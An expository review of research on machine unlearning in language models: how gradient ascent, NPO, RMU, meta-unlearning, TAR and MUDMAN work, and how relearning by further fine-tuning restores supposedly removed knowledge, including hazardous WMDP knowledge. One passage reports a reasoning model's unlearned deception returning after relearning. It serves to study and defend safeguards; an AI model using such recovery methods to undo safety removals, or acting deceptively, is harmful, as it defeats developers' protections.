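Palit and colleagues then trained OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on new facts and tested it on 422 facts it already knew. After training on invented people with random attributes, recall of the old facts collapsed, then partly recovered. After training on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered by itself. The team suggests that the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training doesn't remove it.

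In both cases, the researchers could restore most of the lost facts by removing the largest component of the change in each table of weights since the new training began. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Even the loss that further training did not reverse was therefore mostly suppression.

These experiments did not involve deliberate unlearning, and OLMo was the only large pretrained model in them. But a developer who trains a model to give the same refusal to every forbidden question might well cause a similar common shift, which would hide the answers without removing them. Undoing the shift by the team's method requires the original weights, which someone who downloads only the unlearned model would not have. They could still train the model further, which was enough to restore knowledge of the forgotten pictures in Siddiqui's image classifiers.

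## Testing what a language model still knows after unlearning

A language model can fail every question about a subject while its weights still store most of the answers, so researchers test unlearning by training the model further. What this test can reveal depends on how the unlearning method changed the model and on the material used for further training.

### How three unlearning methods work

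Gradient ascent, the simplest method, trains the model to minimize

L_GA = E[log p(y|x)],

where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the text y after the prompt x, and E is the average over the forget set. This loss has no lower limit. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of log p with respect to the correct word's own score is 1 − p, so gradient ascent pushes harder as the word becomes less likely, and it keeps pushing after the model has stopped producing the word.

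Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, because the model soon produces gibberish on other subjects too. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones. Its loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) E[log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)],

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the same text. The gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight

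W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as p falls. If the original model gave a word a probability of 0.9 and β is 1, the two methods change that word's score as follows.

| Current probability of the word | Push from gradient ascent | Push from NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A smaller β makes the push to forget fade later, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When they made a model forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with training on the retain set gave answers statistically similar to those of a retrained model while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

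Both losses depend only on the probabilities of the model's outputs. Once an answer is very unlikely, NPO almost stops changing the weights, even if they still store the answer.

Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on activations instead. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In its usual form, the loss is

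L_RMU = E_forget[‖h − c·u‖²] + b·E_retain[‖h − h₀‖²],

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and h₀ is the original model's activation for the same text. Here u is the fixed random direction, and c sets how far along it the activations should go, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains. The developer also chooses which layers to train, according to *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026). The other layers keep their original weights exactly, along with any target knowledge they hold.

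Xiao and colleagues looked for a common reason why relearning undoes these unlearning methods. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along the few directions that account for most of the variation. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along those directions, but much less of the change along the others.

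In their simplified theory, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction is about

1 − exp(−kσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and k is a constant. If relearning reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The theory assumes that the relearning data vary along the same main directions as the forget set. That is plausible for text on the same subject but less certain for unrelated text.

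### Material for a relearning test

The choice of training material determines what a recovery means.

| Material for further training | What the test measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole forget set | How fast the target returns | The training can teach the target again |
| Part of the forget set | Whether the rest returns too | The two parts may share information |
| Related text | Whether general material brings back specific knowledge | The text may contain hints |
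| Separate facts | Whether facts return that the training could not have taught | Few subjects divide into such independent facts |

Some researchers also retrain the model on retained data alone, as Siddiqui's team did with pictures. Recovery is then strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but it may take more training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that models recovered with the fewest examples when retrained on the forget set, and more slowly when retrained on retained or unrelated data.

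Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, gave an early demonstration that retraining on partial or related material can recover unlearned knowledge. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, unlearn ten authors from the TOFU dataset. For each author they picked one book, then retrained the model only on text that never mentioned it. After brief unlearning, the retrained model named that book in more than 70% of tests. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. Retraining for more than 40 steps also reduced the success rate, so a tester who measures only at the end of retraining could miss a recovery.

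For WMDP, the team then retrained the unlearned models on related text, using general public information about the subjects. It checked that this text contained no answers to the test questions. Another language model scored the answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with NPO reduced the average to 1, the lowest possible score, and retraining raised it to 5.08. With gradient ascent, the average fell to 1.67 and rose to 5.2 after retraining.

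These figures come from models whose unlearning changed only a small set of added weights. Hu and colleagues found this kind of unlearning especially easy to reverse. The scores may also overstate how much knowledge returned. They measure how relevant and useful an answer seems, so retraining on ordinary prose could raise the score of a model that had been producing gibberish, even if the model recovered few facts.

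An experiment with lists of first names avoids this problem and suggests how recovery works. Hu's team trained Llama-2-7B to memorize the lists, some of which contained "Anthony" followed by "Mark", and then made it unlearn them. The team then retrained the model on each list only as far as "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared in the retraining, but the model began to produce "Mark" after "Anthony" again. After 17 steps of retraining, it did so in every test if the original lists had contained the pair seven times, in 23% of tests if three times, and in none if once.

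Gradient ascent makes each word in a passage less likely but may leave the links between words in place. Retraining makes the first word likely again, and the old link then makes the second likely too. A document that repeats the same association many times may therefore be harder to unlearn than one that states it once.

In Hu's tests of RMU, relearning easily restored correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but the team could not get the model to complete sentences about the same material. It is unclear whether RMU had removed something the model needs for free-form answers or whether the retraining was unsuitable. Testing with only one kind of question can therefore overstate or understate what a model still knows.

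### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the further training cannot teach the answers. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the model had learned that date instead, the weights after complete removal should not be predictably different. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y should be zero:

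I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Nobody can calculate how much a large model still knows after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They collect facts that nobody could guess from one another and split them at random into two groups, T and V. A developer makes the model unlearn both groups. The tester then trains the model on T and tests it on V. If the model can answer questions about V again, the answers must still have been in its weights, because T does not contain them.

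The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The subjects were the dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from different fields, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger compared RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on statements of every wrong answer offered for each question. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5%. Their recovery rate is

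accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same training.

For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods. The need to protect other knowledge does not explain the failure, because training on T still restored much of the accuracy on V even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on retained questions dropped to 25%.

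The result was different for recently learned facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. That accuracy corresponds to a recovery rate of at least 31%, so by this test the two methods had removed nearly all the model's knowledge of the birth years.

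Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one set of fine-tuned facts, so this explanation needs further testing. If it is right, TOFU and similar benchmarks make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge a model learned in its original training, the kind developers usually want to remove.

They also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to be present. They trained only the first half of the model's layers on birth years, until the model was 98% accurate. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some birth years while preserving others. Accuracy on the suppressed birth years fell to 35%, although the weights that had learned them were unchanged. Training on T raised it to 83%.

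A model could still pass the test without having lost the facts. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might reveal only T. The test also does not suit general skills such as programming, because training on one set of problems helps with another.

### Scoring a recovery

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly before unlearning, 30% after it and 65% after further training. The simplest score divides the accuracy it regained by the accuracy it had lost:

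(65 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 35/50 = 70%.

Some of the gain may be new learning. If a never-taught baseline reaches 40% after the same training, the corrected score is

(65 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 25/40 = 62.5%.

The correction also stops the score from depending on the model's accuracy straight after unlearning. Because the simple score does depend on it, it can favour a method that barely worked. If accuracy had fallen only to 60% and then risen to 65%, the simple score would be 5/20 = 25%, although the model would end up knowing just as much. The corrected score would still be 62.5%.

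The original model might also improve with further training, so Deeb and Roger train it on T too. If it rose from 80% to 85%, the corrected score would be 25/45, or about 56%. Their recovery rate would be 65/85, or about 76%. It is higher because it does not subtract the baseline, so a model with no leftover knowledge would still score 40/85, or 47%.

Sampling error can matter as much as the choice of formula. Deeb and Roger give a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points for their accuracies. An error of up to that size in the 65% alone could put the corrected score anywhere from about 49% to 76%.

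For the cybersecurity knowledge that Xiao's team removed with RMU, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, then rose to 54.6%, so the simple score is 90%. If a model never taught this knowledge could only guess among four answers, the corrected score is 91%. The correction makes little difference here because unlearning had reduced accuracy almost to chance.

### The form of a sentence

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that relearning depends more on whether the new text shares its sentence form with the forgotten text than on whether it shares a topic. Researchers had first assumed that a shared topic worked best. Yoon, Hong and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could give an author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth. They then trained one group of models on other questions about the same authors, and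 a second group on questions that also asked for a full name, but about different authors.

Training on name questions about other authors consistently restored more names than training on questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, name questions about other authors brought the forgotten names back within a few training steps, while questions about the forgotten authors restored none even after many. This is striking because the questions about the forgotten authors often contained the names the model was supposed to produce.

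To measure similarity of form, Yoon's team used

similarity = 1 − d/m,

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and m is the length of the longer one. The name questions about other authors averaged 0.45 and the questions about the same authors 0.23. This is a crude measure of grammar, because two sentences with the same structure but different words can score low. The contrast between the two sets of questions is better evidence than the scores.

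The team also reanalysed an earlier benchmark, BLUR, in which training on text closer in topic to the unlearned material had restored more of it. BLUR's sets of related text were larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When the team used equal numbers of steps and counted the best result at any step, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about the character. Counting the best step may overstate the effect of weak training sets, since chance variation can produce a high score at one step, but every set has the same opportunity for such a score.

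The finding fits the common shift that Palit's team observed when a model learned new facts. If unlearning mainly trains a model not to answer questions of a certain form, then training it to answer such questions about anyone could undo the unlearning. A tester who uses only text on the same topic could miss this and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

### Signs of reversibility inside the model

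Relearning on the whole forget set is the least informative design, but it becomes more useful when researchers also examine the model's activations. Xu and colleagues did both with Yi-6B after making it unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. Unlearning by gradient ascent, with a term that protected other text, lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of retraining on the forget set raised it to about 77%. Researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone how much of this gain was recovered knowledge and how much was new learning.

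A model's activations help to show whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only stopped the model from expressing it. Xu's team used centred kernel alignment to check whether inputs that produced similar activations in the original model still did so in the unlearned one. Other measures tracked how far the main directions of the activations had turned or shifted. These measures showed little change after a single round of unlearning, which suggests that the model had kept the features it used to process the forgotten text. Xu's team explains that small changes to weights near the output can ruin a model's answers without disturbing those features.

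Repeated unlearning could do more damage. The team sent models up to 100 removal requests in a row. In some runs, accuracy collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set, but relearning restored it. Prompting tricks and worked examples did not restore the knowledge in these models, so a developer who tried only those would have wrongly concluded that the loss was permanent. Relearning failed in other runs, where activations had changed throughout the network.

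It was very hard to permanently remove only the target knowledge. Xu and colleagues found one case, which they call "seemingly irreversible". They limited relearning to no more examples than the forget set contained, so more training might have restored the knowledge. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, report a similar range in image generators, from concepts that return after training on a few pictures to others that return slowly or hardly at all.

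### Savings for a single fact

Faster relearning might come from familiarity with the names and the style of question rather than from a surviving fact. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated these possibilities by giving copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B different prior exposure to the same invented facts. One copy learned the correct answer to a question about an invented entity. A second saw the entity and the answer equally often but never together. A third learned a wrong answer to the same question.

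Zhou then trained all the copies on a stream of new facts. After 100 steps, when the first copy had lost most of its advantage, Zhou interrupted this training and taught every copy the correct answer. Averaged over measurements in the first 16 updates, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 0.177 more in the copy that had known it than in the copy that had only seen its parts, an extra factor of about 1.19 in the odds. The copy that had learned a wrong answer did not have this advantage, so practice with the question does not explain the effect.

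Zhou estimates that earlier learning saved about 18% of the updates needed to learn a completely new fact (savings of about 0.18 in Ebbinghaus's terms). The effect is modest, but the second copy is a much closer match than most never-taught baselines. The model forgot because it learned other facts, not because of an unlearning method. The forgetting was also incomplete, since the first copy still favoured the correct answer slightly more than the second when relearning began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for that difference. The same design would work well on models that have gone through deliberate unlearning.

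### Return after later edits

Developers may edit a model many times, and a later edit can partly undo an earlier one. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (Schessl, 2026) tested a method that calculates which part of each table of weights carries a fact and subtracts it, without any training. Schessl used it to remove a fact about the Eiffel Tower from three small models, then one about the Colosseum and finally one about insulin. After each edit, Schessl measured the average of −log p over the tokens (the pieces of words that models read) in the correct answer about the Eiffel Tower. This average is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability.

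In Qwen2-0.5B, this loss was 0.05 before any edit and 8.91 after the first. It fell to 5.21 after the Colosseum edit and to 4.85 after the insulin edit, although neither edit concerned the Eiffel Tower. In Qwen3-0.6B, it fell from 13.20 to 9.88 after the insulin edit. The third model, TinyLlama, had barely learned the fact before any edit, and its loss changed little.

The figures are less dramatic when expressed as probabilities. In Qwen2-0.5B, the typical probability of each token in the answer fell from about 95% to 0.01% and then rose to 0.8%, so the model would still rarely have given the right answer. A model that had never learned the fact might well give the answer a higher probability than 0.01%, so the later edits may have partly reversed an excessive suppression without restoring any knowledge. A comparison with such a model would help to settle this. Schessl also used only one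 sequence of three edits and reports no margins of error.

The order of edits mattered too. In Qwen3-0.6B, Schessl removed facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in each order. The loss on the Colosseum fact, which neither edit targeted, was 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other. Schessl recommends repeating the check for removed knowledge after every later edit. That seems prudent even if the partial return turns out to be small, because a test of one version of a model is weak evidence about the next.

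### The dispute over "unlearning"

Relearning tests have strengthened the case for a more precise vocabulary. In their position paper, Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs and RMU as obfuscation, because it scrambles activations. Their own, narrower meaning of "unlearning", which depends on a list F of the training examples to remove, comes down to one condition:

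Dist(unlearned model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ,

where D is the full training dataset, Dist compares the distributions of models that the two procedures produce, and τ is the largest difference allowed.

They are also concerned about abilities that a model derives from its training examples. Suppose a developer has, without permission, trained a model on solutions to mathematical problems. Making the model fail those problems would not be enough if the solutions had also taught it to solve many others. By their definition, the developer should compare the model's general mathematical ability with that of a model retrained without the solutions.

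Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, agree that "unlearning" covers two different problems. They call the one Yoon's team means "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the other, which starts from a few examples of a concept or behaviour and aims to match a model that never trained on any example of it. If researchers adopted both proposals, "unlearning" would have two incompatible technical meanings.

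Untraining and unlearning can need very different edits. Suppose a developer wants to untrain two circles in a model that learned to recognize shapes from many circles. A model retrained without those two would still recognize them because it had seen others, so untraining them requires almost no change. To unlearn circles in Triantafillou's sense, the developer would have to make the model as bad at recognizing them as one that had never seen any.

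In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of removal: suppression of behaviour, weakening of the internal representation, and true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. None of the methods they reviewed reaches the third level. A narrower definition of unlearning would stop a developer from presenting suppression as true forgetting. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) cites a warning by Cooper and colleagues against treating unlearning as a general solution to the policy problems of generative AI.

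The definition of unlearning also changes the result of a relearning test, because it determines the baseline. In the scoring example, a model that had never been trained on the subject reached 40%, which gave a corrected score of 62.5%. If the developer wants to remove only the influence of certain documents, the baseline is a model retrained without them, which might reach 60% because other documents cover the same subject. The corrected score is then (65 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 25%. By these figures, the model has lost most of what those documents added but still has most of its knowledge of the subject.

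## Reactivating a network's knowledge before editing it

Unlearned models often recover the target knowledge because their weights still hold it. One proposed remedy is to make the model use that knowledge again before trying to remove it, much as an experimenter gives a rat a reminder before a drug. These reactivate-then-edit methods usually make unlearning more resistant to further training. But the benefit is inconsistent, and in the main experiment that measured the effect of reactivation separately, another part of the method helped much more. Nobody has shown that reactivation helps erase the knowledge rather than just make it harder to recover.

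### Knowledge behind a closed gate

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest that ordinary unlearning makes circuits dormant. A circuit is a group of connected weights that together produce some behaviour. Once a circuit has almost stopped affecting the output, changing its weights barely changes the loss, so their gradient is close to zero. Unlearning then leaves the weights nearly unchanged, and later training can reactivate the circuit.

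A network with two adjustable numbers shows how this could happen. Its output is

v × sigmoid(b),

where sigmoid(b) = 1/(1 + e^(−b)) acts as a gate, nearly closed when b is very negative and nearly open when b is large. The number v stands for the stored knowledge and starts at 2. If unlearning tries to lower the output, the gradient on v is simply sigmoid(b).

| Gate | Output | Gradient on v | Steps to bring v to zero |
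|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly closed (b = −4) | 0.036 | 0.018 | About 1,100 |
| Nearly open (b = 4) | 1.96 | 0.98 | About 20 |

The last column assumes a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed gate. If unlearning has closed the gate, further unlearning changes v very slowly. In a copy of the network with the gate reopened, the gradient on v is about 55 times larger. This matters for relearning because reopening the gate restores the old output if v is still 2, but not if v is zero.

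It is less obvious why unlearning would close the gate first. With the gate open, the gradient is 0.98 for v and 0.035 for b, so unlearning should mostly shrink v. But in a large network, many weights control each gate. If b were the sum of 100 weights, each with an input of 1, one gradient step would change each weight only slightly but move b more than three times as far as v.

The hypothesis also has to explain why relearning can reach a circuit that unlearning cannot, since both follow gradients. In the example, the gate responds most strongly when it is half open, so opening it gets easier at first, while closing it further gets harder. With v held at 2, a steady push takes about 47 times as long to move b from −4 to −8 as from −4 to 0.

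### Finding the weights with a retrained copy

Meta-unlearning deals with dormant circuits by using a temporary copy of the model. The name comes from meta-learning, a kind of training that takes account of how later training will change the model. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the model.
2. Train the copy on the forget set until the target ability returns, at least in part.
3. Calculate how the copy's weights should change to make the ability worse.
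4. Make those changes to the original model, then repeat.

If θ stands for the original's weights and φ for the copy's, the two updates are

φ ← φ − α∇L(φ)

θ ← θ − η∇L_unlearn(φ),

where both losses use the forget set, and α and η are learning rates. The second line changes the original's weights but calculates the gradient from the copy's.

Suppose the original has v = 2 and b = −4, and training has raised the copy's b to 4. With η = 0.1, the first update lowers the original's v to about 1.9, even though its own gate is closed. About 20 such updates bring v to zero. The original never has to regain the ability, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards.

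This works only if a change that damages the copy also damages the original. The two diverge as they train, so the developer has to make new copies periodically.

Some meta-learning methods do not reactivate the target. In *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning*, Huang, Foo and Liu (2024) also update a temporary copy of the network, but they train the copy to forget by giving the forget set random labels. They then test it on retained data to find which knowledge the real update should spare.

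### Training against a simulated attacker

Before anyone proposed the dormant-circuit hypothesis, researchers were already using retrained copies to simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a public model, so that they could make the attack fail.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out to build models that remain useful for their intended tasks but need so much data or computing power to adapt to a harmful one that an attacker would rather start from scratch. In a small experiment, their method largely prevented a language model similar to BERT, an early and fairly small system, from learning to identify people's gender, though the model could still learn to classify their professions. Simpler methods that did not simulate the attacker's training failed to make the harmful adaptation significantly harder.

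Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to large language models with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They first apply an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. They then simulate several fine-tuning attacks at each step and train the model to reduce

a·E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + b·L_retain(θ),

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, E is the average over attacks, and L_TR is low when the attack has failed.

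The choice of L_TR was crucial. When the team maximized the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make the error enormous for the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Maximizing entropy, which spreads the attacked model's predictions more evenly over the possible next words, worked better and eventually obstructed the simulated attacker throughout its training.

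Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, including many not used in training. TAR resisted them far better than 12 other safeguards at similar levels of general ability. The attackers had limited resources, such as 500 training steps, and the team did not try to stop anyone who could afford a large share of the cost of training the original model.

Later tests of defences against relearning have been less encouraging. TAR gave no added protection in Siddiqui's image classifiers. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that several well-known unlearning methods slowed the relearning of hazardous biology only at low learning rates, and that none prevented it once the experimenters had tried enough learning rates.

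A defence can also fail suddenly when an attacker uses slightly more data. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes training QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model, with an extra loss term meant to make relearning harder. The model was deceptive on about 4% of test questions after relearning on 10 examples, and on about 85% after 25.

### Slowing relearning without removing knowledge

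Meta-unlearning could also work without exposing hidden knowledge. In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied it to Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. They wanted the model to relearn a removed concept slowly if someone tried to restore it, and to lose related harmless concepts in the process. For example, fine-tuning the model to produce nudity again would damage its ability to depict skin.

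The mathematics shows how the method could achieve both aims. Let g be the gradient of the ordinary training loss L on the removed concept, and r the gradient of the same loss on retained material. For one small fine-tuning step of size τ, their objective is approximately

−L + τ‖g‖² + τζ(g · r),

where ζ sets the weight of the last term. Minimizing the first term makes the model worse at the removed concept. Minimizing the second shrinks the gradient an attacker would follow. One step of fine-tuning lowers the attacker's loss by about τ‖g‖², so halving the gradient cuts the gain from that step to a quarter. The last term makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that relearning the removed concept raises the loss on retained material.

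Gao and colleagues calculate how changing the original weights would affect the whole simulated attack. The simpler procedure, which copies the gradient to the original weights, has a similar effect. If the unlearning loss is the training loss with its sign reversed, the simpler procedure includes the second term at half strength for small steps.

The retrained copy may therefore help find the weights that store the knowledge, or it may help move the model's weights to values from which relearning is slow, in which case the knowledge could still be there. Recovery would be slow either way, so a relearning test cannot easily distinguish the two explanations.

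### The contribution of each part of MUDMAN

Sondej and colleagues measured how much reactivation contributes. Their method, MUDMAN, combines meta-unlearning with disruption masking and normalization. It trains one copy of the network for a relatively long time and updates the original after each step of the copy's training. Spreading the same computation over several briefly trained copies worked no better.

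MUDMAN protects retained knowledge with disruption masking, which changes a weight only if its unlearning gradient has the same sign as a running average of recent gradients on the retain set. Suppose the unlearning gradients for two weights are 0.5 and 0.9, and the averaged retain gradients are 0.1 and −0.2. MUDMAN lowers the first weight because that reduces both losses, but leaves the second unchanged because lowering it would help with unlearning but harm retained knowledge. Most earlier methods make both changes and then try to repair the damage by training on the retain set.

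Gradients shrink late in unlearning, so normalization keeps the size of the update constant. In one test, researchers made Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, unlearn Python and then retrained it. Its loss on Python after retraining was 4.80 without normalization and 8.51 with it. A higher loss means that less of the ability had returned.

The main experiments used Pythia-14M, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B. The team tried to remove knowledge of either Python programming or molecular biology. For each version of the method, an automated search tried hundreds of settings to find those that left the highest loss on the forget set after relearning. It rejected any that raised the loss on the retain set by more than 0.05. For Llama, the team also measured accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, allowing general knowledge to fall by at most one percentage point. The smaller models scored no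 better than chance on these questions.

| Part removed from MUDMAN | Effect on resistance to relearning |
|---|---|
| Disruption masking | Much lower, accounting for most of the advantage over TAR |
| Reactivation in a copy | Lower in most setups but not all |
| Normalization | Lower in most setups but not all |

MUDMAN outperformed TAR in every setup, by 40% according to the team's summary. Removing reactivation or normalization never produced a significant improvement. Reactivation clearly helped on the WMDP biology questions. It made no difference when the team tried to remove a tendency towards cruelty, using questions about animal abuse as the forget set. The researchers suggest that such tendencies may be "shallower" than knowledge and skills. If so, their circuits may be easier to reach without reactivation, but the team did not test this.

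Normalization may have some of the same effect as reactivation. In the two-number example with the gate at b = −4, the gradient is 0.018 on v and 0.035 on b. Scaling this gradient to a length of 1 gives 0.45 and 0.89, so v changes almost half as fast as it would with the gate open. This could explain why removing only reactivation sometimes had little effect. The shared effect would be smaller in a large network, where weights outside the dormant circuit would make up much of the normalized update.

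The best evidence for the dormant-circuit hypothesis comes from a smaller experiment. Instead of training a copy, the team calculated the unlearning gradient once, from the model before any unlearning, and kept applying it. At first this worked about as well as full meta-unlearning, but the gradient later became outdated. The gradient contained no information about how an attacker would retrain the unlearned model, but it came from a model in which the target ability was still active, which is what matters under the hypothesis.

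The 40% figure does not show that MUDMAN beats the full version of TAR, because Sondej and colleagues left out TAR's first stage, the initial safeguard. Tamirisa's team considered that stage crucial for good performance before an attack. Leaving it out was reasonable, since Sondej and colleagues wanted to compare only the meta-learning part of each method.

Their relearning test was also fairly weak. It used one fixed learning rate for each type of experiment and 120 to 300 passes through the model. They had searched for settings that made each method resist this kind of retraining, so the results may not hold for an attacker who trains longer or differently. The error bars came from the last trials of a single search rather than from independent repetitions, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

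Sondej and colleagues also did not run a separate-fact test, in which the model relearns some facts and then answers questions about others. They acknowledge that they would need one to determine whether MUDMAN removes abilities or just makes them harder to recover.

### Inactive neurons and relearning

MUDMAN worked best when it changed only the first layer of each multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that seems to store much of a language model's factual knowledge. The explanation Sondej and colleagues propose, which complicates their own hypothesis, is that changing these weights can switch a neuron off. Gradients can no longer change the weights leading into or out of an inactive neuron, which would prevent relearning as well as unlearning.

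Some of MUDMAN's durability may come from suppressing knowledge thoroughly. A sigmoid gate never closes completely, so relearning can slowly reopen it. Many networks, however, use neurons that output exactly zero whenever their total input is negative. If such a neuron stays off for every training example, its weights receive no gradient, even if they still store the old knowledge.

Even a separate-fact test could miss this knowledge, because the test relies on gradients to bring it back. An attacker might still recover it by adding noise to the weights or turning inactive neurons back on. Training other layers could also reactivate a neuron by changing its input. Researchers would also have to try some of these methods to tell whether the knowledge had been erased or just blocked very effectively.

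### Other reasons for relearning

Sondej and Yang (2025), two of MUDMAN's developers, later proposed a different explanation for why unlearning fails. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, they argue that unlearning mostly damages general features that many facts share. For example, a model can become worse at saying that Paris is the capital of France because it has partly lost the concept of a capital. Later training on other material repairs the concept, and the fact returns.

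They calculated that an unlearning update aimed at the fact about Paris would weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the target fact. They also retrained models after 50 unlearning runs. Retraining could reverse only the unlearning that happened after the loss on retained text had risen by more than 0.1%.

This explanation fits well with the finding that disruption masking gave most of MUDMAN's gain, because masking prevents damage to shared features. Both explanations could be true, since unlearning could damage shared features and also leave specific circuits dormant. Sondej and Yang's newer method has no reactivation step. They did not compare it with MUDMAN or TAR, so it is unclear whether adding reactivation would make it more durable.

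A third possibility is that unlearning adds something that hides the old knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to suppress the target knowledge while leaving it intact. Suppose the two-number network keeps v = 2 and b = 4 but gains a new part that subtracts 1.96 from the output. The output is close to zero, but the gradient on v is still 0.98, so v is not dormant and can be found without reactivation.

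Reactivation could still help in that case by increasing the gradient of the loss. NPO's gradient, for example, shrinks once a word has become unlikely, and training a copy of the network until the word is likely again would restore much of the gradient.

Researchers could test the dormant-circuit hypothesis directly by planting facts in known weights. Deeb and Roger have trained a model to store birth years only in the first half of its layers. If the hypothesis is correct, the gradient on the weights that store a birth year should shrink during ordinary unlearning and grow again in a retrained copy. Sondej and colleagues did not report measuring this.

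### Using an activation as an address

Rank-one model editing (ROME), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses reactivation but does no retraining. It runs the model on a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" and uses the resulting activation as an address for the edit. ROME treats a weight matrix in one MLP as a memory that returns an output for each address, and it changes the matrix so that the subject's address returns a new output.

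If W is the table, k the activation and y the desired output, the simplest version of the edit is

W′ = W + (y − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk).

The edited table returns y for k and leaves the output unchanged for any activation perpendicular to k. The full method also accounts for which directions the model uses most often, to limit side effects.

The two-weight linear network from the discussion of relearning shows why such a precise edit might not last. Its weights were (1, 1), and item B had the input (0.6, 0.8) and the output 1.4. Editing that output to zero changes the weights to (0.16, −0.12). Because the two items' inputs overlap, the edit also lowers the output for item A, whose input is (1, 0), from 1 to 0.16. If later training restores A, the first weight returns to 1 and the output for B rises to 0.50, more than a third of its original value.

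Evidence about ROME itself is limited. Sondej and Yang cite an investigation by Jacques Thibodeau in which editing a fact about "cheese" did not affect the same fact about "fromage", the French word. An edit made through one word can therefore leave the knowledge available through another. This result makes complete removal unlikely, but it does not show how the edited fact would respond to further training.

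Edits made with related methods have not proved durable. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning could restore concepts in image generators after reliable and efficient concept erasure (RECE), which also calculates its edits with a formula. In Schessl's experiments, a fact about the Eiffel Tower became somewhat more likely again after edits to other facts. Neither result is a separate-fact test of ROME, but they give little reason to expect that using an activation to locate an edit makes the edit last.

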